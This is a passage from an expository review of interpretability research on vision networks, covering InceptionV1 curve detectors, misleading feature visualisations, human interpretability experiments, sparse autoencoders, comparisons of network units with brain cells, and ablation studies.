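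Rotating a photograph also rotates its shadows, textures and everything else, so a tuning curve made this way doesn't show that the unit is responding to the curve itself. To test this, the team drew its own curves and varied their angle and curvature separately. The drawings that produced the strongest activations closely resembled the generated images, and activated the units up to 24 standard deviations above their average for the dataset.

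This result is good evidence that a curve alone is enough to activate the unit, but it doesn't show how the unit behaves at the modest activations that photographs usually produce. The unit doesn't activate for most photographs, so the average and standard deviation behind that figure include many images without a suitable curve. A drawn arc is also a much purer stimulus than almost anything in a photograph.

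Each unit activated over a wider range of angles when the arcs were more tightly curved. This is because a tighter arc contains more curve orientations, from none in a straight line to all of them in a full circle, so it is more likely to include the one the unit prefers.

### How well the four claims hold up

There is strong evidence that curves cause the unit to activate. In the drawings, only the curve varies, and the activation changes with it. The attribution pictures suggest that curves also cause the activation in photographs, at least when the activation is high.

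The units respond to drawn curves with a wide range of radii, and the colour of a curve and whether its shape is filled in make little difference. But the team found that barely perceptible changes in angle or curvature could change the activation by several standard deviations, and it saw the same problem in Gabor-like units as early as the second layer. These tests varied only two properties of a simple drawing, and the team expected that changing pixels freely would reveal worse cases. A tuning curve with a point every 20 degrees may therefore make the response look smoother than it is, so anyone repeating the measurement should use much smaller steps.

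Showing that the units respond only to curves is harder, because experimenters can only test the alternatives they think of. Olah and colleagues tested angles as the most likely alternative. A corner activated the units when one of its arms lined up with part of the preferred curve, and activated them more when both did. Rounding the corner increased the activation further. Straight edges also partially activated the units over a narrow range of orientations. Olah and colleagues treat these responses as a natural by-product of how the network detects curves. This is reasonable, although a later unit can receive the same weak activation from a shallow curve or a well-placed edge. They claim only that any other stimuli that activate the units are rare or have weaker effects.

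Tests with drawings can easily mislead, as they did for unit 4a:406 in the following layer. The unit seems to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds, confusingly, at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The team thinks "tilted circle in three dimensions" is a better description, but acknowledges that choosing between an abstract shape and an object in this layer is partly a matter of judgement.

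The family claim is only approximately true of the ten units, because their combined tuning curves have two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Other units that respond to curves at two different angles partly fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports further curve features spread over several units.

### Reading the method from the weights

The tests so far use only the images shown to the unit and its outputs. The weights are separate evidence because they show how the network computes those outputs. The curve units get their main inputs from line units and simpler curve units in the previous layer.

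Each connection between two of these units is a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When Olah and colleagues plotted the grid between an early curve unit and a mixed3b unit with the same preferred angle, the positive weights themselves formed a curve. A simplified version for a unit that prefers arches would look like this:

```
  0   0   0   0   0
  0   1   1   1   0
  1   0   0   0   1
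  0   0   0   0   0
  0   0   0   0   0
```

A full arch activates the early unit at all five marked positions, which together contribute 5 if each activation is 1. A corner or straight edge that matches the arch in only two places contributes 2, which explains the partial responses to those shapes. Early units that prefer the opposite angle have negative weights along the same arc, so curves facing the wrong way push the sum below zero. In mixed3b units that prefer other angles, the pattern of weights is rotated to match.

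A convincing account of a mechanism should allow someone to rebuild it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand instead of training it. The network follows the sequence they had found in InceptionV1, in which Gabor-like filters feed simple line units, these feed better line units and early curve units, and those feed the final curve units. It has around 50,000 weights, far too many to choose individually, but most are rotated copies of a few basic patterns.

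On drawn curves with a range of radii and angles, the hand-built units responded roughly as the learned ones do. This is stronger evidence than any of the pictures, because units built from a mistaken account of the mechanism would probably have failed. But the comparison covers only drawn curves, and the hand-built units tolerate variations in colour and texture less well than the learned ones. Olah and colleagues mention that the learned units also have many small weights whose role they don't understand. Some of these weights may provide the missing tolerance, and they could also serve a second function that hasn't been identified.

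The weights leading out of the curve units are also consistent with curve detection. Units in the next layer use their outputs to respond to circles, spirals and surfaces that curve in three dimensions. Testing whether the network's final answers depend on the curve units is a separate step that requires switching them off. Olah and colleagues also found similar units in AlexNet and two other networks, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

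### When generated images mislead

Researchers rarely spend months studying a single unit. More often, they look at a generated image and a handful of photographs, then name the unit. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how far the generated image alone can be trusted. They call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's generated image without changing how the unit responds to relevant test images.

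Their first demonstration altered InceptionV1 so that a unit which responds to photographs of feathers produced a generated image of a doughnut. They added a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for generated images. This is an easy distinction, because generation starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. With F for the activation of the original feather unit and D for that of a doughnut unit, the new unit in effect computes

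A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and the second equals F. The new unit therefore responds to feathers. During feature visualisation E is 0, the second term vanishes and the first equals D, so the only way for the program to raise the activation is to draw a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small modification they could make the units produce any image they liked, including the Mona Lisa.

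A second version needed no classifier. Generated images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues added a component to each unit that stays at zero until the activation exceeds anything photographs produce. The images generated for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 were then nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

These demonstrations show that a unit's picture can be completely unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs. They don't show that the curve units' pictures are wrong, because nobody had tampered with the InceptionV1 that contains those units. To look for the same problem in ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues proposed feeding generated images back through the network. If a picture for a "cat" unit represents how the network processes cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier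 layers as photographs of cats do. Comparing two different photographs of cats gives a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect. They found that the network processed generated images largely along different paths from photographs, and concluded that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. They also proved that its reliability can only be guaranteed when one already knows a lot about the network.

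The objection is weaker against the curve units than against a typical unit deep in the network. Fewer layers separate the curve units from the pixels, which leaves less room for separate paths, and the attribution pictures show that photographs activate them through curve and line units in the layer below. Without the generated images, there would still be reason to think these units detect curves, but little reason to trust the name of a unit that was named mainly from such an image.

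### Asking other people what a unit detects

The curve study also depends heavily on its researchers' judgement. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether outsiders can tell what a unit responds to. They chose 767 units at random from nine networks, including InceptionV1, which they call GoogLeNet, and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people recruited online.

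In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. The reference images were photographs in some trials and generated images in others. About 30 people completed trials for each unit, and the experiment included extra trials with obvious answers to exclude anyone who wasn't paying attention.

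With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so if people either recognised the feature or guessed, they recognised it in about 60% of trials and guessed correctly in half of the rest. They did worse with generated references for every network tested, including a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, although generated images helped more with that network than with the ordinary ResNet-50. Larger networks and larger training sets made no practical difference, and participants did slightly worse with the newer designs in the study than with GoogLeNet, from almost a decade earlier. Networks whose answers were more like people's did not have more understandable units either.

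The 80% figure comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues report that performance dropped sharply when the photographs were less extreme. This matches the experience with 3b:379, where the strongly activating images were obvious but even an expert had trouble with the weak ones. People can also choose correctly when they are wrong about what the unit detects. Someone who thought 3b:379 detects clocks would choose correctly whenever the more activating photograph happened to show a clock.

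Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that people can sometimes choose correctly in this task by elimination, because the least activating images show what the unit does not respond to. To measure this, they repeated the task for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about the feature. Without elimination, participants should have been right about half the time. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines information between them instead of sliding filters across it. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the original study, 83% to 80%, but ViT-B/32 exceeded its new baseline by more, about 26 percentage points compared with 23.

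Participants who answer by elimination can still learn something true about a curve unit if they notice that the images that activate it least contain curves facing the wrong way. But the baselines differ between networks, so the original scores are a poor basis for ranking the networks.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants couldn't solve by eliminating a wrong answer. Participants saw a generated image for a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heat maps showing where the feature was active in each photograph. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in a short sentence. Each feature was a direction, meaning a weighted combination of a layer's units, because single units often respond to several unrelated things.

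Some features are active in one small spot and others across half the image, so the score measures the activation at the clicked point relative to the image's average. A click on a point with average activation scores 50, and a click on the maximum scores 100, whichever feature is involved. Suppose the average is higher than the activation at 70% of the pixels, and the participant clicks on a point with higher activation than 91% of them. That point is 21 of the 30 percentage points above the average, so the click scores 50 + 50 × 21/30, or 85.

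The study covered six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled photographs, and the other four are foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data so that other programs can build on them. After quality checks, the analysis included about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Network | Trained on | Clicking score (median) | Agreement between descriptions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
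| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 71.0 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 |

Agreement measures how close in meaning people's descriptions of a feature are, and identical descriptions score 1. On both measures, all four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the labelled network of the same size. DINOv3 and CLIP had almost the same clicking scores as the smaller ViT-S, so the gap depends partly on which labelled network they are compared with. Networks that classified images more accurately did not have more understandable features, and neither did networks that relied on the same image regions as people. With six networks, however, only a very strong relationship would have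 shown up.

Features were easier to locate and describe when their activations were concentrated in a small part of the image. Across the six networks, this concentration had a correlation of 0.91 with the clicking score. Features were also easier to understand in networks that matched people's judgements of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass. On one set of these judgements, the closeness of the match had a correlation of 0.84 with the clicking score and 0.85 with the agreement between descriptions. On a second set, the correlations were weaker and could have arisen by chance. People's confidence was a poor guide by comparison, since they felt surest about DINOv2, whose features they located least accurately.

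Neither study singled out curve units, and Colin and colleagues tested only each network's final features, whereas the curve units of InceptionV1 come fairly early. A compact arc should be among the easier things to locate. Researchers could test the description "curve at this angle" directly by giving it to people who have never seen the unit's images and asking them to predict the unit's activation on patches drawn from its whole activation range. A second group would make the same predictions from a rival description, such as "rim of a clock". If the first group did no better, the results would not justify the extra precision of the word "curve".

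## Finding features spread over several units and comparing them with brain cells

The ten curve units in mixed3b don't cover every angle. InceptionV1 might not detect curves at the missing angles, or it might detect them with several units at once. Tests of single units can't distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a layer has only two units, A and B, and the network has to tell three kinds of curve apart.

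| Curves in the image | Unit A | Unit B | A + B − 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that opens to the left | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| One that opens to the right | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| An arch | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Both sideways curves, no arch | 10 | 10 | 10 |

This layer represents the arch as a direction spread over units A and B. Their tuning curves peak at the two sideways curves, so looking only at those peaks could miss the arch. A unit in the next layer can detect it by adding the two activations and subtracting 10. Each unit also responds to more than one feature, so an activation of 7 in unit A could come from an arch or from a faint curve that opens to the left.

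As the last row shows, this arrangement makes the next layer detect an arch that isn't there when both sideways curves appear together. The network can tolerate such errors if they are rare, and most features are absent from most parts of most photographs. Researchers use the term "superposition" for this way of fitting more features into a layer than it has units, and they suspect that it is why so many units are polysemantic.

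### How a sparse autoencoder works

A layer has infinitely many directions, so a researcher needs a way to choose which to examine. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a set of directions from another network's activations. The researcher runs the original network on many photographs and records the activations of a layer's units at sampled positions. Each record, x, is a list with one number per unit.

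The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes one weighted sum of x for each feature and replaces negative sums with zero. The results, f₁, f₂ and so on, are the feature activations. The second half, the decoder, uses them to rebuild the record:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here d₁ is the direction of the first feature, meaning the pattern of unit activations that goes with it, and b is a constant. Training adjusts both halves to bring the rebuilt record closer to the original.

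There are usually several times as many features as units, so the autoencoder could rebuild the same record in many ways. Training therefore also penalises the sum of the feature activations. In the example above, the autoencoder could rebuild the arch's record, (7, 7), from 7 of the direction (1, 0) and 7 of the direction (0, 1), which add up to 14. If it has learned the direction (0.71, 0.71), it can rebuild the record from 9.9 of that direction alone. Both are accurate, but the second has a smaller penalty, so training favours giving the arch its own direction. Some autoencoders have no penalty and instead keep only a fixed number of the largest feature activations.

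The autoencoder's training doesn't involve names or labels, so a person still has to work out what each feature responds to, using the same photographs, generated images and drawings as for single units.

### Curve features between the units

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the network. The autoencoder for layer mixed3b had eight times as many features as the layer has units. She sampled ten positions from each training photograph, favouring those with large activations because most positions, such as those in plain backgrounds, produce small ones. Each autoencoder processed about 5 billion samples.

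She then repeated the earlier test with drawn curves of different angles and radii. Some features closely matched the known curve units, while others filled several of the gaps by peaking at angles where no single unit did. InceptionV1 therefore had curve features at those angles, but no units devoted to them.

Gorton also examined unit 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. She suspected that the double feature was a failure of the method, so she trained two more autoencoders with larger penalties. The double feature became weaker and the two single ones stronger. This supports her suspicion, but it also shows that the features a researcher finds depend partly on the penalty they choose.

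Unit 376 is more relevant to the difference between outline and texture. It responds to boundaries, particularly those with fur on one side. The autoencoder appears to separate a general boundary feature from a feature for furry boundaries at the same angle. Later layers could use either feature, so calling 376 a boundary unit doesn't establish whether the network uses it to detect an animal's outline or its coat.

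Gorton presents these cases as examples and does not try to show systematically that they are typical. InceptionV1 divides mixed3b into branches with different filter sizes, and in her main experiments she trained the autoencoder only on the 5 by 5 branch because she expected each feature to stay within one branch. She later trained on all the branches together and found that this assumption was wrong, since even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 by 5 branch. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so the new curve features are probably still valid, but single-branch autoencoders will miss features that are spread more widely.

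### One block for every orientation

If autoencoders can keep finding curve features between the existing ones, it is unclear how many there are. Suppose that as a curve rotates, the layer's activations move around a circle. Ten evenly spaced directions would leave some curves 18 degrees from the nearest direction, and rebuilding such a curve from that direction alone would give an error of 31% of the circle's radius. Keeping every error below 10% would take 32 directions. But two coordinates, horizontal and vertical, can describe every point on the circle exactly.

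*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups directions into blocks. Each block has a list of coordinates, which can be positive or negative. For every record, the method calculates the length of each block's list (the square root of the sum of its squares), keeps a fixed number of the longest and sets the rest to zero. The length measures how strongly a feature is present, and the coordinates show which version it is, such as the angle of a curve. The coordinates (3, 4) and (−5, 0) both have a length of 5, but they could stand for curves at different angles.

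Fel and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data made by adding up circles, spheres and other known shapes. Single blocks accounted for 93% to 97% of the variance in each shape, compared with 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. They built these data to fit the method's assumptions, so the result shows that blocks can find such shapes where they exist, but not that InceptionV1 contains any.

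In InceptionV1, one block of 16 directions was active for drawn curves at every angle. A circle needs only two directions. To see what the others do, Fel and colleagues rotated a drawn curve through a full turn and recorded the block's output. They split this output into Fourier modes, waves that repeat a whole number of times per turn, and the first three accounted for 89% of the variance.

| Mode | Share of variance | Repeats every | What it encodes |
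|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 360° | Which way the curve faces, so an arch differs from a cup |
| 2 | 18% | 180° | The line along which the curve faces, so an arch and a cup are the same, but differ from sideways curves |
| 3 | 12% | 120° | Finer differences in angle; three curves spaced a third of a turn apart are the same |

Encoding the third mode allows later units to have narrower tuning. A unit that receives only the first mode, as cos θ, still has 87% of its maximum activation when the curve is 30 degrees away from the preferred angle. A unit that adds equal amounts of the first three modes, cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ, has 46%. Olah and colleagues observed earlier that some curve units respond equally to curves facing opposite ways, and Fel and colleagues suggest that this may be because these units receive the second mode.

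Enough Fourier modes can describe any response, including noise, so finding higher modes is not remarkable in itself. Fel and colleagues therefore ran a null baseline, in which they kept the first mode of the block's input and replaced everything else with random noise of the same total strength. After this input passed through the block, the second and third modes each held about 0.04% of the variance, compared with 18.3% and 12.0% for real curves. An input with only the first mode produced no higher modes. These results rule out noise and the block itself as the source of the higher modes, so they must come from the network's response to the curves.

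The percentages don't rule out separate detectors. A detector with a narrow peak at one angle also produces higher modes, because a single slow wave can't form a narrow peak. Ten or twenty such detectors spaced around the circle could give similar percentages. "One continuous feature" and "many curve detectors" are therefore partly two descriptions of the same activations.

Fel and colleagues go further and argue that the large number of curve features comes from the sparse autoencoder rather than the network. This is plausible for Gorton's features, which changed with the penalty, but less convincing for the ten original units, which are in the network whatever method is used to study it. In DINOv3, a vision transformer, blocks of two to four directions did have the advantage of describing the activations in fewer bits than single directions, but Fel and colleagues did not report this comparison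 for InceptionV1's curves.

### Curve features in a vision transformer

All the curve features so far come from a convolutional network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a search for features in every layer of three vision transformers. The researchers trained autoencoders that keep only the largest feature activations, then labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the autoencoders' features easier to interpret than single units.

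In the second layer of a transformer trained on labelled photographs, each curve feature responded to curves at one angle. Together, these features covered all 360 degrees.

The researchers also estimated which earlier features contributed to a feature for curves that form the upper half of a circle. They multiplied each earlier feature's departure from its usual activation by the effect that a small change in it would have. In the largest contributions, colour-contrast features fed into line features, line features into a simple curve feature, and line and curve features together into the final one. This closely resembles the sequence in InceptionV1, but it is only one example, and the estimates leave out how the transformer combines information from different patches.

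A corner feature in the transformer's first layer responds only when the corner fits within one image patch, whereas convolutional filters aren't tied to a fixed grid. The two designs learn similar curve features despite this difference, which suggests that the features depend more on the photographs and the training than on sliding filters.

### Showing the same shapes to AlexNet and to monkeys

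The most direct way to test how closely a network's tuning matches a brain's is to show its units the images that neuroscientists have already shown to brain cells. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2018) did this with AlexNet, using the closed shapes from Pasupathy and Connor's experiment on macaque V4. The set contained 51 shapes, each at up to eight rotations, for 362 images in all.

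They described each unit with a model developed for V4 cells. The model multiplies two bell-shaped tuning curves, one for the curvature of a piece of boundary, from a dent to a sharp point, and one for its position around the centre of the shape. For example, unit 113 in AlexNet's second layer seemed to respond most strongly to a sharp point at the upper left, at 135 degrees, with a tuning width of 23 degrees. If the point moved 45 degrees around the shape, the model predicted a response of exp(−45² / (2 × 23²)), or 15% of the maximum. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.78, similar to that for the best V4 cells.

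In every layer of AlexNet after the first, the typical correlation was somewhat higher than in 109 V4 cells. But a cell's response to the same image varies from one presentation to the next, which lowers its correlation with any model. After Pospisil and colleagues corrected for this variation, the median correlation was higher in V4 than in any layer.

Two controls show that the fitting procedure did not automatically produce high correlations. In a copy of AlexNet with random weights, only about 14% of units had correlations above 0.5, and none had correlations as high as those of the best units in the trained network. When the researchers shuffled each unit's activations among the shapes, 99% of the correlations were below 0.07.

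V4 cells tend to keep their preferences when the shapes move, but unit 113 did not, despite the good fit to its responses in the centre of the receptive field. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but the shapes it preferred there had almost no relationship to those it preferred in the centre. Its responses to photographs showed that this was because it responds to lines at a particular angle, whether they belong to an object's boundary or to a texture. The pointed shapes had activated it because they had a long edge in the right place.

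Units kept their preferences better in later layers. The typical unit matched or came close to the typical cell in a second sample of 39 V4 cells only in the last four of AlexNet's eight layers. Very few units in the network with random weights did so, so sliding filters alone don't produce this tolerance. The unit that did best on both measures was in the second-to-last layer and responded to starfish and upright ears like a rabbit's.

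Pospisil and colleagues then tested the most V4-like units on photographs. In the middle layers, many responded to parts of object boundaries. One responded most strongly to the rounded lower edges of light objects, especially dogs' paws, and another to upward points such as wolves' ears and steeples. In the last layer, the best photograph activated these units more than eight times as strongly as the best plain shape, compared with about twice in layers two to four. Late units therefore seem to respond to other properties as well as shape, such as texture and colour.

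The researchers also used the best-matching AlexNet unit for each V4 cell to predict that cell's responses directly. The unit made better predictions than the curvature model for 53 of the 109 cells and worse predictions for the other 56, but few of the differences were large enough to be reliable. For most cells, the unit and the model also captured much the same part of the response, so the match between units and cells largely reflects tuning for boundary curvature and doesn't extend to everything V4 cells do.

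### Rotating objects for late units and cells

V4 sends signals to the inferotemporal cortex, where cells respond to more complex shapes and whole objects. In *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, Tripp (2016) compared cells in this area with the last three layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, another convolutional network.

Earlier recordings had shown that most inferotemporal cells respond best to an object at one angle, and less as it turns away. A minority respond to two opposite views, and very few respond equally to all. Tripp rotated a bent wire, a scooter and a human head in depth and plotted the activations of units in both networks. He also turned pictures of a banana, a shoe, a car and a staple within the image plane and plotted the activations of AlexNet units. Most of the units had several peaks at different angles. Some units in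 AlexNet's third-last layer had narrow peaks like the cells, but two instead of one. Tripp suggests that they may have two because the training set included mirror images of the photographs.

The human head was a partial exception. Some units responded most to the front and others to both profiles, as face-selective cells do, though with somewhat broader tuning. The networks also resembled the cells in the range of object sizes they responded to, but they were more sensitive to missing parts. When black squares covered half of a shape, the VGG-16 units barely responded to any shape, while inferotemporal cells responded less strongly but still preferred the same shapes.

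The comparison of rotation tuning is fairly rough. Tripp took the cells' tuning curves from figures in earlier papers, and the objects shown to the networks were similar but not identical to those shown to the cells. Each plot shows ten units, and the judgement that they have several peaks was made by eye. The cells' responses to partly covered shapes also develop over time, which these networks can't reproduce.

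Testing single units could also produce some of the extra peaks. If a late unit carries several features, as unit 359 seems to, its tuning curve will combine their peaks. Repeating the test with directions from a sparse autoencoder would show whether the underlying features have one peak each. If they do, a later layer could read an object's angle from these features much as it could from the cells.

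### Receptive fields with two parts in mice

Comparisons that start from a list of shapes can only find the kinds of tuning the shapes were designed to reveal. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) instead showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice, recorded thousands of cells in V1, and trained a convolutional network to predict each cell's response.

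They used this network in place of the brain to search for images. For each cell, they generated the image with the highest predicted response, then 20 more that differed from each other as much as possible but were each predicted to reach at least 85% of that response. This is similar to feature visualisation with a reward for variety, except that they could show the images to the same mice and measure the real responses. Across 500 cells, the varied images produced an average of 75% of the response to the best image.

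Many of the cells had receptive fields with two parts. One part required a particular pattern in a fixed place, while the other accepted any piece cut from a suitable texture. To test this, the researchers built new images from one fixed pattern and one piece of texture. These images produced 86% of the response to the original varied images. Images with texture across the whole receptive field produced 31%.

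For about three quarters of the cells, the texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues then showed the predictive network bird photographs in which they had replaced the bird and the background with stripes. For 99.1% of the simulated cells, the best image contained a boundary between two kinds of stripes. The stripes differed only in width for 39% of cells, only in angle for 22%, and in both for 38%. These percentages come from the predictive network, not from recordings.

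Olah and colleagues had described similar units in InceptionV1, which they called high-low frequency detectors. These units respond to fine detail on one side of the receptive field and coarse patterns on the other. Such a change in detail often marks the border between a sharply focused object and a blurred background. Ding and colleagues also draw the parallel, though they refer to artificial networks in general and don't mention InceptionV1. The parallel is based on similar descriptions of the units and the cells. Showing the mouse cells' preferred images to high-low frequency detectors would be a stronger test, particularly if the images used different pieces of the same texture.

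### What animal recordings can show about people

Recordings from animals measure single cells, so they can show that a brain contains cells with a certain tuning, and a researcher can compare a cell's tuning curve directly with a unit's. Macaques are a better guide to people than mice, and Ding and colleagues say it is important to find out whether their results generalise to other species, such as monkeys. They cite behavioural evidence that people often see the region with finer detail as the object and the coarser region as background. This makes a similar mechanism in people plausible, but it doesn't show that people have the same cells.

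Like the earlier recordings, these recordings don't show what a cell contributes to recognition, since an animal may also use a curved boundary to reach for an object or to separate it from the background. The comparisons with networks have the same limitation. Pospisil and colleagues point out that AlexNet and the monkeys had seen very different images, and suggest that object boundaries are useful for a wide range of images and tasks. If so, systems that use boundaries for different purposes would still be likely to have similar tuning.

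Behavioural experiments can address this more directly. For high-low frequency detectors, an experimenter could draw objects whose borders consist only of a change from fine to coarse texture, then measure how often people and a network name them correctly. If people succeeded and the network failed, the network might have these detectors but not use them to recognise shapes.

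## Changing the network or its training images to see which features it needs

A network can contain curve detectors without using them to choose a label, so tuning curves and comparisons with brain cells don't show whether it relies on them. To test this, researchers change the network or its training images and see whether its answers change. They can switch off units in a trained network, plant a new feature in the training images to compete with the objects, or fix the first layer in advance so that later layers receive only certain kinds of information.

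### How ablation works

To test a unit by ablation, the experimenter sets its activation to zero for every image, runs the network on images that were not used in training, and compares the network's accuracy with the intact network's. With the toy digit readers described earlier, this test distinguishes the network that relied on the bar unit from the one that did not use it.

*Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) explains why ablation is necessary. Researchers often rank units by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the label from the units' activations. These probes rank highly selective units as the most important. But a probe only shows that the activations contain useful information, while ablation tests whether the network's later layers use it.

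An experimenter can also fix a unit's output at its average instead of at zero. Suppose a unit outputs 5 for every image, and a unit in the next layer has a constant of −5 that cancels it. The first unit carries no information, but setting it to zero would disrupt the second, whereas setting it to its average of 5 would not affect it. However, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* that fixing units at their averages damaged networks more than fixing them at zero, so they used zero. One possible reason is that many units output zero for most images, which would make zero a more typical input to the next layer than the average.

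### Class selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know whether the units that respond mainly to one category are the ones a network needs most. They measured each unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the category that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other categories. If a unit averages 9 for waterfalls and 1 for everything else, its selectivity is 8/10, or 0.8. A unit that responds equally to every category scores 0, and one that responds to a single category scores 1.

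Class selectivity differs greatly from selectivity for an angle. A unit that responds only to curves at one orientation could have a class selectivity of only 0.2, because many objects contain such curves. Its average response might be 6 for clocks and 4 for other categories.

Morcos and colleagues tested a fully connected network trained on MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they measured how much ablating it increased the network's error on new images. The correlation between this increase and class selectivity was only 0.095 in the digit network. It was −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, so ablating more selective units tended to increase error less. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective units increased error no more than ablating unselective ones.

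Most of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came from the early layers, where edge detectors usually are. A unit that detects edges in all kinds of objects would have low class selectivity, so the result is compatible with heavy reliance on edges, although it doesn't test for it. Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly class-selective units may even harm a network, and that studying such units in isolation may be misleading. They acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features, so their conclusion may not apply to units that detect edges or curves.

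### Damage to particular categories

An average over all categories can hide a large effect on one category. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the test with AlexNet and ResNet-18 and also calculated the change in accuracy for each category. They trained the networks on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

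One unit in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Ablating a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall category by 50 points. Overall accuracy averages over 365 categories, so a 50-point loss in one lowers it by 0.14 points if the others don't change. For more than half of the units in the layer, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points.

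The worst of 365 results will always show some damage, even if a unit does nothing special. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared ablating units with ablating random directions. To ablate a direction, they rotated the layer's activations into a new set of coordinates, set one coordinate to zero and rotated the activations back. With two units, for instance, removing the direction halfway between them turns activations of (10, 0) into (5, −5), which changes both units without switching either off. The images and categories were the same as before, so a bad result could arise by chance just as easily. Ablating units still did more damage to the worst-hit category than ablating random directions, which suggests that the specialisation is real.

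Class selectivity now predicted importance fairly well. Removing a more selective unit tended to do more damage to the worst-hit category, even though more selective units tended to matter less for overall accuracy. A simple classifier, given each unit's selectivity for the various categories, correctly predicted which of the 365 categories would suffer most for 38% of units in networks it had not been trained on. This is far better than chance, but it means that what a unit responds to is only a rough guide to what the network uses it for.

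*Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) helps reconcile the two sets of results. Deleting selective units reduced accuracy on the corresponding category and improved it on the others, and deleting some of them improved overall accuracy. A unit that responds to beds raises the scores for bedrooms and hostels, which helps the network classify photographs of those places but can cause mistakes when a bed, or something similar, appears elsewhere.

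### Training networks with less selectivity

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a part that the rest of the network has learned to work with. It doesn't show whether the network had to learn that part. Similarly, random filters did far more damage in a finished network than in networks that had them from the start of training.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed class selectivity during training. They used the formula

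loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

Training reduces the loss, so a positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. Selectivity was averaged within each convolutional layer and then across layers, so that the largest layers didn't dominate. The average excluded the output layer, because its units have to be selective for the network to classify images. Each setting had 20 training runs with different random starting points.

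The results for a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, were as follows.

| α | Average class selectivity | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | About the same as with ordinary training |

A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 kept its accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and lost only about 2 percentage points when selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy much more. Even the smallest increase lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy, which dropped to about 25% at an α of 5.

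A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading a selective feature over several units, as with the arch in the two-unit example from the previous section. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest class selectivity. The selectivity of this combination also declined as the penalty grew, so the networks had not just moved the same information into other directions. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed about the same. These layers are close to the output, which has to separate the categories.

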